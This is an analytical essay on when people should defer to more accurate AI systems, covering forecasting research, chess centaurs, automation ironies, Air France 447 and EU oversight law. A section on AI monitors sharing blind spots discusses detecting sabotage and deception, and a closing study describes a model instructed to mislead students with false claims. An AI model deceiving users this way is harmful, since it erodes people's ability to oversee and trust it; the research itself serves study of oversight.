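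*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, though they may also have differed in other ways. The paper's main finding is that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A defender of deference might accept such modifications as a compromise, because small changes to a good forecast usually reduce accuracy less than rejecting it does.

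### Epistemic authority

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) develops a version of the view that applies to belief in general. It adapts Joseph Raz's idea that a legitimate political authority's orders replace the reasons on which people would otherwise act. Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives another person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces the person's own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. In her view, a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

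Suppose a man picks a mushroom and thinks it is edible because of its colour and smell. A mycologist examines it and says it is poisonous. If the man merely added this opinion to his own reasons, he might decide that the colour and smell together outweighed it. But the mycologist has already taken the colour and smell into account, so the man would be counting them twice, the second time with a beginner's understanding of what they mean. On Zagzebski's view, he should set his own reasons aside.

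This is close to the argument from the override condition. A person who replaces their own reasons with an authority's belief never overrides it, so h and f are both zero and they are right exactly as often as the authority. If they sometimes let their own reasons tip the balance, they will do worse unless the ratio of h to f is high enough. The broken leg remains an exception because the formula has never included it. Deference is therefore easiest to defend when the authority has all the information the person has.

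Zagzebski's theory is about people, who have beliefs and can intend to share them. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald considers the objection that AI systems have neither beliefs nor intentions, and develops an account of authority under which they can still qualify. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine had argued in 2024 against regarding AI systems as authorities. They accept that some systems predict better than people, but hold that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that the systems lack. They argue that a person who has properly mastered a system can form a joint agent with it, which can be an authority. The disagreement may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous, provided the answers are reliable. It matters more to someone who also wants an explanation, or who wants to know whether the system will be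 reliable in a new kind of case.

Other objections apply whichever account is right. One is that an AI's reasoning can be opaque. The man can ask the mycologist whether she noticed the smell. If he cannot find out what an AI took into account, he cannot tell whether its answer already reflects his evidence or whether his evidence is a decisive fact that the AI missed. He should use it only in the second case.

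A system may also outperform people at a task that doesn't match their goal. The model in the MBA experiment, for example, predicted a measure of success that gave credit for a prestigious employer. A school that hopes to train people to run charities could accept the model's predictions as accurate and still reasonably reject its top candidates.

It can also be hard to identify the authority. In the laboratory, experimenters know which forecaster is better and can show participants the record. Outside the laboratory, the people who would gain most from deferring are often the least able to judge who deserves it, and a system that excels at one kind of question may do poorly on another that looks similar. Under Zagzebski's condition, a person must conscientiously judge that the authority is more reliable, and someone with no evidence about the system's record on their kind of question cannot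 do this.

Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all their own reasons has no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers whose opinions are evidence to weigh. A narrower remedy, suggested by the override condition, is to override only when an answer is absurd. Suppose someone does this with a system that is right 95% of the time, and so rejects 5% of its wrong answers and 0.1% of its right ones. They reject wrong answers at 50 times the rate they reject right ones, well above the 19 times that the condition requires. Over 10,000 two-option questions, they correct 25 errors and spoil about 10 right answers. The gain is small, but it shows that a person can defer almost always and still use common sense to correct some errors.

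### From predictions to values and government

All these arguments concern questions with right answers. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether deference should extend to decisions about how society is run. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The reasoning resembles the case for statistical prediction. Proponents argue that if AI had clearly proved better than people at tasks such as curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, to keep those decisions in human hands. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once statistics show the cars are safer.

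Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Mills quoted rivals who rejected a broader transfer of power. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have "the agency over the future". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

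Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but held a mixed view on letting it do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had also used the phrase "terrible idea" earlier that month, about gradually handing over society's future.

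Amodei would accept limits on some automation, including slowing deployments that threaten severe job losses and restricting how autonomously AI builds its successors. According to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

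Amodei's distinction limits the argument from accuracy. Passengers in a self-driving car mostly agree about what counts as a good journey, and anyone can count crashes. Citizens disagree about what a government should aim for, so there is no agreed value for *a* in the override condition. Amodei's own objection would apply even if there were one. He compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that a central authority's greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. On this view, people's claim to govern themselves does not depend on how well they do it.

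An AI that rules on every claim for disability benefit completes a task but also exercises power over the claimants, and many other decisions similarly combine the two. Its accuracy could be a good reason to let it judge whether a claimant meets the rules. But a record of applying the rules correctly is not evidence that it would set good ones, because setting them means weighing taxpayers' interests against claimants' needs.

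Some writers would go further than Amodei if they could be sure of the AI's values. The biologist and essayist Ruxandra Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals were the ones they wanted it to have. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish this, or how most of humanity would ever consent. The problem of identifying an authority arises again here, and people may be unable to take the power back if they have misjudged.

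Others think a handover is coming whether or not anyone wants it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged people to reject what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will displace humans as the driving force in society. He said in an October lecture that people in the industry expect this because they find it inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

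Critics also doubt that the companies' stated positions determine what they will do. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but argues that most AI companies oppose a handover without having a better plan. Every alternative Mowshowitz knows of is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

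## The view that people and machines do better together

A person who always defers to a better performer loses the cases where they were right and the machine was wrong. The woman with the 100 questions had 10 such cases. If she and the AI could keep its 80 right answers and add her 10, they would score 90, although she alone scores 20 points lower than the AI. Combining people and machines can therefore improve results even when one is weaker, provided that they make different mistakes and there is some way of telling which to believe.

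### The ceiling on what a person can add

Imagine a perfect chooser who sees both answers and picks the right one whenever either is right. The chooser's accuracy is

P(AI right) + P(person right and AI wrong)

and no method of choosing between the two answers can beat it. If the errors are independent, the questions that the AI gets wrong are no harder than average for the person, and the second term is the AI's error rate times the person's accuracy. The table shows the result for a person who is right 60% of the time. The last column assumes correlated errors, with the person right on only 30% of the questions that the AI gets wrong.

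| AI alone | Ceiling, independent errors | Possible gain | Possible gain, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 12 points | 6 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 3 points |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

The possible gain shrinks in proportion to the AI's error rate. But if the two made errors independently, this person could still correct six in ten of the AI's errors, however few it made. Correcting that share may justify the effort where a single mistake can kill someone.

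Questions that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, with laypeople on eight sets of questions that ranged from expert knowledge to spotting deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the laypeople's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right where the AI was wrong on about 15.5% of the questions, but they were on only 8.9%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would therefore give an accuracy of about 78%, instead of 84%. About half of this shortfall arose because some sets of questions were hard for both the people and the AI.

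### When a weaker partner still adds information

Real teams have no one who always knows which partner is right, so they have to infer it from the two answers and each partner's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model of this inference and tested it on 1,200 pictures, each shown at four levels of noise. Five image-recognition networks and at least six people, from a pool of 145, gave each noisy picture one of 16 labels, such as "bear" or "oven".

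In the model, each partner has a hidden score for every label, and the true label's score tends to be higher than the rest. A person's scores produce a choice and a confidence rating of low, medium or high, while a network's produce a probability for every label. The correlation ρ measures how much the two partners' scores deviate in the same direction on the same picture. The model estimates its parameters from pictures with known labels, then uses the partners' answers on a new picture to infer its most probable label.

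Let d be the distance between a partner's average score for the true label and for a wrong one, in units of the scores' random spread. If both partners have the same spread, the pair's d follows from

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ is zero the squares simply add up, so even a poor partner contributes something. The contribution falls as ρ rises, and it disappears when ρ equals the weaker partner's d divided by the stronger partner's. (Past that point it becomes positive again, because the weaker partner's scores help to reveal the noise that the two share.)

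In the picture experiment, ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a network, but about 0.7 between two people or two networks. The formula shows how much this difference helps an AI that is right 80% of the time on a task with two options.

| Partner added to the AI | Correlation with the AI | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI, right 80% of the time | 0.7 | 81.9% |
| A person, right 75% of the time | 0.4 | 82.1% |
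| A person, right 70% of the time | 0.4 | 80.7% |
| A person, right 60% of the time | 0.4 | 80.1% |

The person who is five points weaker than the AI adds slightly more than a second AI would, but the person who is ten points weaker adds less. Steyvers and colleagues found the same narrow range in their data. They counted a pair of one person and one network as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, and this happened only when the person and the network were about equally accurate.

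The formula also shows how far a realistic combination falls below the ceiling. If a person is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their scores are uncorrelated, together they reach 90.4%. They would reach 96% if the correct answer were chosen whenever either of them had it. Most of the person's useful answers are lost because nothing distinguishes them from the person's many mistakes.

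Confidence ratings can help combine human and machine judgments. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three language models which of two versions of a research abstract gave the real results. The models did slightly better than the scientists. When the researchers weighted each answer by confidence, adding a scientist improved every team of one, two or three models. Without the confidence ratings, the benefit was no longer reliable. The researchers chose test items on which models and scientists performed similarly, because scientists might have had nothing to add to a far better partner.

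### Learning to defer

Steyvers and colleagues' method needs both partners to judge every case. Learning-to-defer algorithms save the person's time by sending each case to only one of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel published one such method in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag another in 2020. The algorithm trains on the facts of past cases, the right answers and the person's answers. It then estimates whether the machine or the person is more likely to be right about a new case, and hands the case over if it is the person. Handing over cases whenever the machine is unsure can go wrong, because the person may find the same case even harder. The machine can also be trained together with the rule for handing over cases, so that it specialises in cases the person gets wrong.

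The system that was right on 95% of routine cases but only 35% of unusual ones has an overall accuracy of 80% when 25 of every 100 cases are unusual. Sending those 25 cases to a person who is right on 60% of them raises overall accuracy to just over 86%.

Routing each case to a person or an AI works only if something about the case predicts which will do better. Xu and colleagues tried a simpler form of routing based on how confident the AI and the people were. It raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The AI's reported confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to when people should step in.

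### Human-plus-engine chess

People have tested this view in chess for longer than in any other field. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, and the next year he played in the first event in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, engines and mixed teams, which became known as centaurs. Two amateurs who were good with the software won the first tournament.

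Shoresh and Loewenstein write in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) that centaurs, teams of people and chess engines, consistently came first in freestyle chess tournaments, though engines could already beat the best people. The record is less clear, because a team "driven by the program Hydra", which ran on special-purpose hardware, won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006).

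The people in these teams mostly decided which engine to follow when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). According to a Business Insider article on centaurs, they also ruled out some moves so that the engine could spend its time on better ones. They seldom overruled an engine with a move of their own.

The best evidence beyond anecdote comes from *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone. It judged the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. The two measures can differ because Stockfish's second choice may be almost as good as its first. Hardware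 and engines were not assigned at random, so the comparison cannot isolate what the people added.

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported a more direct comparison, from a tournament in which centaurs played 96 games against engines playing alone. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. If the two sides were equally strong, a split of wins at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. The centaurs won 20 of their 24 games as White, and Nickel, who directed the tournament, concluded that their advantage came mainly from preparing openings. However, the people lost time operating the software and made slips, while an engine on its own could use every second, including its opponent's thinking time.

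By 2017, adding a human to a chess engine brought little gain. One participant in that year's main freestyle event put the share of draws at 89% in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. In another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, the same player wrote that centaurs (humans playing with engines) were still better than engines alone, but by so little that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength".

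Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, developed in the same way a few years later. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a position in which the engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn, but the pawn was worthless because the opponent could set up an unbreakable blockade. Edwards found another move, which led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Such chances became rare once engines began to use neural networks. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Players drew 119 of the 136 games in that final, according to Slashdot. In the next final, the first wins that Uski (2023) reported in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* came after a competitor died, and ten players shared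 the title.

The draws alone do not prove that the people had become useless. Both sides had engines, and if perfect play leads to a draw, small differences in skill will rarely decide a game. A proper test would match a champion's set-up, on equal hardware, against an engine playing without human help. But the centaur's main job was choosing between engines, and a program now does that. Marginal Revolution reports that engines again differ enough for the choice to matter.

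Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a centaur, a chess team of a human and a machine, to find out how much it could gain from choosing better between the two players' moves. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with an engine called Leela, and had a "manager" choose the move whenever the two disagreed. Scores run from 0 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game.

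| Who chose the moves, with partners of similar strength | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| A strong chess engine as manager (best version) | 0.50 |
| A manager trained only on the results of games | 0.54 |
| A manager that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The manager trained on results beat the expert manager, which suggests that knowing the partners' strengths matters more than being good at chess and fits the success of the two amateurs. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither manager improved on Leela alone. The manager that could simulate the opponent did improve on Leela, using Maia's moves only sparingly. A few good human-like moves can decide a game even alongside a far stronger engine, but the manager needed information that no real player has to find them.

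People disagree about how far the lessons of chess apply beyond it. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the essayist Gwern's prediction that no useful human-machine team will last more than ten years before the human becomes a liability. A commenter objected that games with fixed options and no hidden information are a poor guide to other work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not, then, have drawn general lessons from chess when centaurs (teams of a human and an engine) were winning. The commenter's objection is still reasonable, because a chess engine has access to the whole board and the same goal as its human partner, so the human has no private information or different view of the goal to contribute.

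### Dividing the work

Supporters of combining people and machines can reply that the shrinking limit on what a person can add applies only when both judge the same case. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that groups of people often outperform their best member by dividing the work, and asks why anyone should be involved in a decision if they would do best by always following the AI. If the person and the machine do different parts of a job, the person no longer has to catch the machine's mistakes.

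In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, for example, King (2026) says that AI is superhuman at searching the literature, analysing large datasets and running simulations, while people have better practical knowledge of experiments and better judgement about which questions are important. This division may not last. King also argues that machines can already automate the individual components of science, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them.

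Splitting a task into parts can also leave out something essential. Xu and colleagues had the AI break each question into about nine parts and pass the ones it was least sure of to people. This helped when the parts were independent, as in some searches for facts, but it did not help people detect deception. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI produced subtasks about gardening, and no one was assigned to check whether the other party was behaving suspiciously.

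Dividing the work between people and machines is easier to defend when people know something the system does not. Meehl's observer, who knows that the man has broken his leg, can correct the formula even if it is very accurate on ordinary evenings, and needs no special skill at prediction to recognise the case. But the observer could also type the fact into a system able to use it and leave the judgement to the machine. Values are harder to hand over. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one may not know what they want until they have thought about the options, and the AI's accuracy about survival rates cannot settle that choice.

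### Why a person may catch what another model misses

The argument from different mistakes is particularly useful in AI safety, where developers often use one model to check another. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. Suppose a model makes 100 harmful mistakes and an AI monitor catches 90. A second AI monitor, equally good on its own, might catch only two of the remaining ten if it has the same blind spots as the first. A person who catches 60% of such mistakes would find six of the ten if the person's errors were independent of the monitor's. The person would also need to raise few enough false alarms that the developers kept listening.

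Both sets of correlations support the premise. In Steyvers and colleagues' picture experiment, networks resembled each other more than people. In Yáñez and colleagues' study, the difficulty of abstracts correlated more strongly between language models than between the models and the scientists. But those models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, an older system, and models from one family probably share more blind spots than models from different companies.

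Xu and colleagues' deception tests come closer to real oversight. In one set, people and the AI were about equally accurate, but people caught attempts to manipulate someone and the AI caught technical threats. In another, people spotted signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations. The AI's confidence was no better than chance at showing which of its verdicts were wrong, so an overseer could not have used it to decide which cases to send to a person.

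## The view that people must keep their own skill and judgement

People need skill to correct an AI's mistakes, and they mostly keep a skill by using it. People who favour calibration, deference or combination judge reliance by the decisions it produces. Those who hold the fourth view add that relying on a machine changes the person relying on it, in ways that the accuracy of any single decision does not show.

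If the woman with the 100 questions copies the AI every time, she scores 80 instead of 60, and copying is her best choice on each question. Suppose that after three years of this she would score only 52 on her own. Her results never fell during those years, but she is worse off if the AI becomes unavailable or begins to fail on a new kind of question. On the fourth view, she may have relied on the AI too much even where it was right, because she missed some practice each time she copied an answer.

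### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic version of this argument comes from process control. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators' main tasks are then to watch the automatic system and to take over when it goes wrong.

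Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it does not maintain. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

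Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people most easily recall what they use often. Operators come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once operated plants manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

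Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time. People who stop actively controlling a process lose the skill and the awareness of its current state that they need to take control again. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

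Monitoring an automated system is difficult too. Experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. An automatic controller might offset a leak by gradually opening a valve, so that the water level looks normal until the valve can open no further.

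The last step of Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to machines that outperform their users. Managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer may weigh more factors, more quickly, than any person could follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is unclear how the operator can tell which ones to accept.

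The paper suggests remedies, each with a drawback. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on simulators. Designers could have the computer make decisions using methods and speeds that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge supports the argument with scattered studies but does not estimate how often such failures happen, and some of the evidence favours automation. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

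### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against flying too slowly.

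The engines and control surfaces still worked, and the speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The procedure called for careful control of pitch and thrust, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flying limits, and it stalled, meaning the wings lost much of their lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

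Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The automation handed over control at a difficult moment to pilots whose ordinary work had not prepared them for it. The copilots had never trained in flight at high altitude to handle the aircraft manually or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and expecting the warning. The BEA doubted that such exercises prepare crews for the shock of a real failure, because trainees largely know what is coming, and this doubt also applies to the simulator training Bainbridge proposed as a remedy.

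The accident is weaker evidence that people lose skills they once had. The copilots may never have acquired the skill they needed, which is closer to Bainbridge's concern about later generations. The BEA also identified other causes. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed, and the steering guidance on the displays vanished and reappeared. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed was very low, while the aircraft was still stalled. The copilots also coordinated poorly. A single crash also cannot show whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because investigators cannot study the accidents that autopilots prevent.

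### What people may lose

Writers who worry about dependence on AI fear several losses. Each fear combines a testable claim about how dependence affects people with a claim about what is valuable, which experiments cannot settle.

| Possible loss | Empirical claim | Claim about value |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | People perform worse unaided after relying on AI | Some abilities are worth having even if nobody needs them |
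| **Ability to supervise** | People who stop doing a task miss more of the system's errors | People should be able to answer for what a system does on their behalf |
| **Independence of judgement** | People stop forming their own views | People should live by their own conclusions, even less accurate ones |
| **Variety of opinion** | Users of the same systems come to think and write alike | A society is better for containing many ways of thinking |
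| **Bargaining power** | Users who cannot manage without a system accept worse terms | Nobody should be at a provider's mercy, even a kind one's |

Studies of deskilling test the first claim directly. People can lose a skill and still be able to supervise work that requires it. For example, a manager who can no longer write a program may still be able to test one. But Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who lose skill may also become worse at judging when to trust an AI system, which would lead them to rely on it even more.

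Judgement is harder to assess, because many personal choices have no agreed right answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to make peace with his brother and follows its advice without thinking further. If the advice is good and the brothers are happier for it, someone who cares only about results will see no loss, but someone who values independence may still object that the man never worked out for himself what he owed his brother. A defender of deference can reply that choosing a reliable adviser itself takes judgement, though this is less convincing if the man consults the chatbot out of habit.

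Variety in judgement can disappear even as accuracy improves. For example, 100 clinics might each see 20 rare conditions. Working alone, each clinic misses any given condition 10% of the time, and the clinics' mistakes are independent. They make about 200 mistakes in total, but around 90 clinics recognise each condition and can alert the others. If they all adopt one AI system that always recognises 19 of the conditions and always misses the other, the total falls to 100 mistakes, but every clinic misses the same condition, so none can alert the others.

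Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar risk when many organisations in a critical sector, such as infrastructure, use the same AI systems. They also cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less diverse ideas and converged on similar phrasing, even after they stopped using it. These experiments support the empirical claim about variety, at least for writing, but do not show how much variety a society needs.

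A buyer's bargaining power depends on its alternatives. A hospital whose radiologists can still read scans unaided can refuse a steep price rise from its AI supplier, at least for a while, but it may have to pay if they have lost that skill. If several companies sell equally good systems and switching is easy, the hospital can refuse without keeping any human skill. Skill matters more when there is only one supplier, or when all the suppliers change their terms together.

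### Arithmetic, maps and the price of practice

People have handed skills over to machines before, apparently with little harm. Few adults do long division by hand, and many drivers could not plan a route with a paper map. Nobody has time to keep up every skill that a machine can replace, and the hours spent practising one of them could be used to learn something else.

A rough calculation shows when practice is worth its price. Suppose the woman can stay at 60% accuracy by answering one question in 20 on her own, and would otherwise decline to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Each practice question costs her 20 points of expected accuracy, so practice lowers her average by one point while the AI is available. When the AI is unavailable, practice is worth 10 points. If q is the share of questions on which it is unavailable, practice improves her overall accuracy when

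10q > 1 − q

or when q is more than 1/11, about 9%. For a service that is down one day in 1,000, practice does not pay. But if mistakes made during a failure are 1,000 times as costly as others, the threshold falls to about one in 10,000. An airline might be in that position, while someone who uses AI to choose films is not.

The calculation assumes that the woman knows when the AI has failed. Calculator users can usually tell, since a broken calculator tends to be obvious and someone with a rough idea of the answer can spot a mistyped digit. This is one reason to teach children arithmetic even if they will use calculators. But an AI's wrong answer may look just like a right one, in which case the woman needs her skill even on days when the AI seems to be working, because without it she may not notice the error.

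Access to AI is also less secure. A calculator keeps working whatever happens to the company that made it, but a company that runs an AI service can raise the price, replace the model or close a customer's account. Satellite navigation falls in between, because drivers can lose the signal but can usually stop and ask someone the way.

The comparison with a calculator also fails if the system pursues aims that its user does not share. A provider might design a chatbot to favour its own products, or training might unintentionally make the chatbot sycophantic. A person who can no longer judge its answers would struggle to notice either problem. They could ask a second AI to check the first, but this helps less if both have the same bias.

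Even then, not everyone needs the skill. A society could keep enough experts to check its machines and take over if necessary, much as most people rely on a few doctors. But experts usually learn by doing routine work, and if machines take over that work, the next generation may have no way to become experts. Some failures also develop within seconds, too fast for any expert to help, and Bainbridge accepts that these need a reliable automatic response. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the plant.

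### The competent overseer in law

The European Union's AI Act assumes that people can stay competent enough to oversee machines. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of possible "automation bias".

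The rules are stricter when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under the law for purposes such as policing or border control. More generally, Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

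These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The requirements for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). A general duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

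Article 14 addresses part of Bainbridge's problem by requiring systems that people can understand and stop. But people who know about automation bias may still be unable to resist it, and neither article explains how overseers should stay competent once the system does most of their work. An official who approves 200 automated benefit decisions a day may have the authority to override them but no longer be able to tell which ones are wrong.

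Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the common assurance that there is a "human in the loop". They argue that in robotics the phrase describes a real control loop, in which an operator receives information from sensors and sends commands back to the machine. In automated decision-making it may mean only that someone receives information, with no evidence that their involvement changes anything. They cite Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies assume without examination that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that such policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Wilson and colleagues also note that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so giving a person a nominal role may leave those affected with less protection.

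## Can people tell when a more capable system is wrong?

An overseer with the authority to stop a system still has to notice when it is wrong, and the four views differ on how often people can. Calibrated trust requires people to identify the particular answers that deserve less trust. A person can improve on the results of a better-performing machine only by rejecting its wrong answers far more often than its right ones. Defenders of deference expect most people to fail at both, while those who want people to keep their own skills think success depends on practice.

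Researchers can use the override condition to study this dispute by measuring h, the share of wrong answers that people override, and f, the share of right answers that they override. Overrides help only if the ratio of h to f is high enough for the system's accuracy.

### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI adviser that keeps misleading them. In the first three of its four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The students got about half of the questions right.

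The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a chosen answer, using false claims if necessary. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer. Only some students learned the right answer after each conversation.

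| Students who switched on the fifth question | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2:** unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3:** confident and right, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| **Experiment 3:** confident and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

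Without feedback, the students learned nothing useful about the adviser. In experiment 3, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. A difference of that size could easily be chance. People outside the laboratory often get little feedback too. They tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the outcome of financial or career advice may take years to appear and have many causes.

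Feedback taught the students which adviser to trust, but it did not help them notice when a reliable one made a mistake. In experiment 3, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, so the 67% who followed the previously reliable adviser all switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their trust was calibrated to the adviser's record but had no resolution, meaning that it did not distinguish right advice from wrong.

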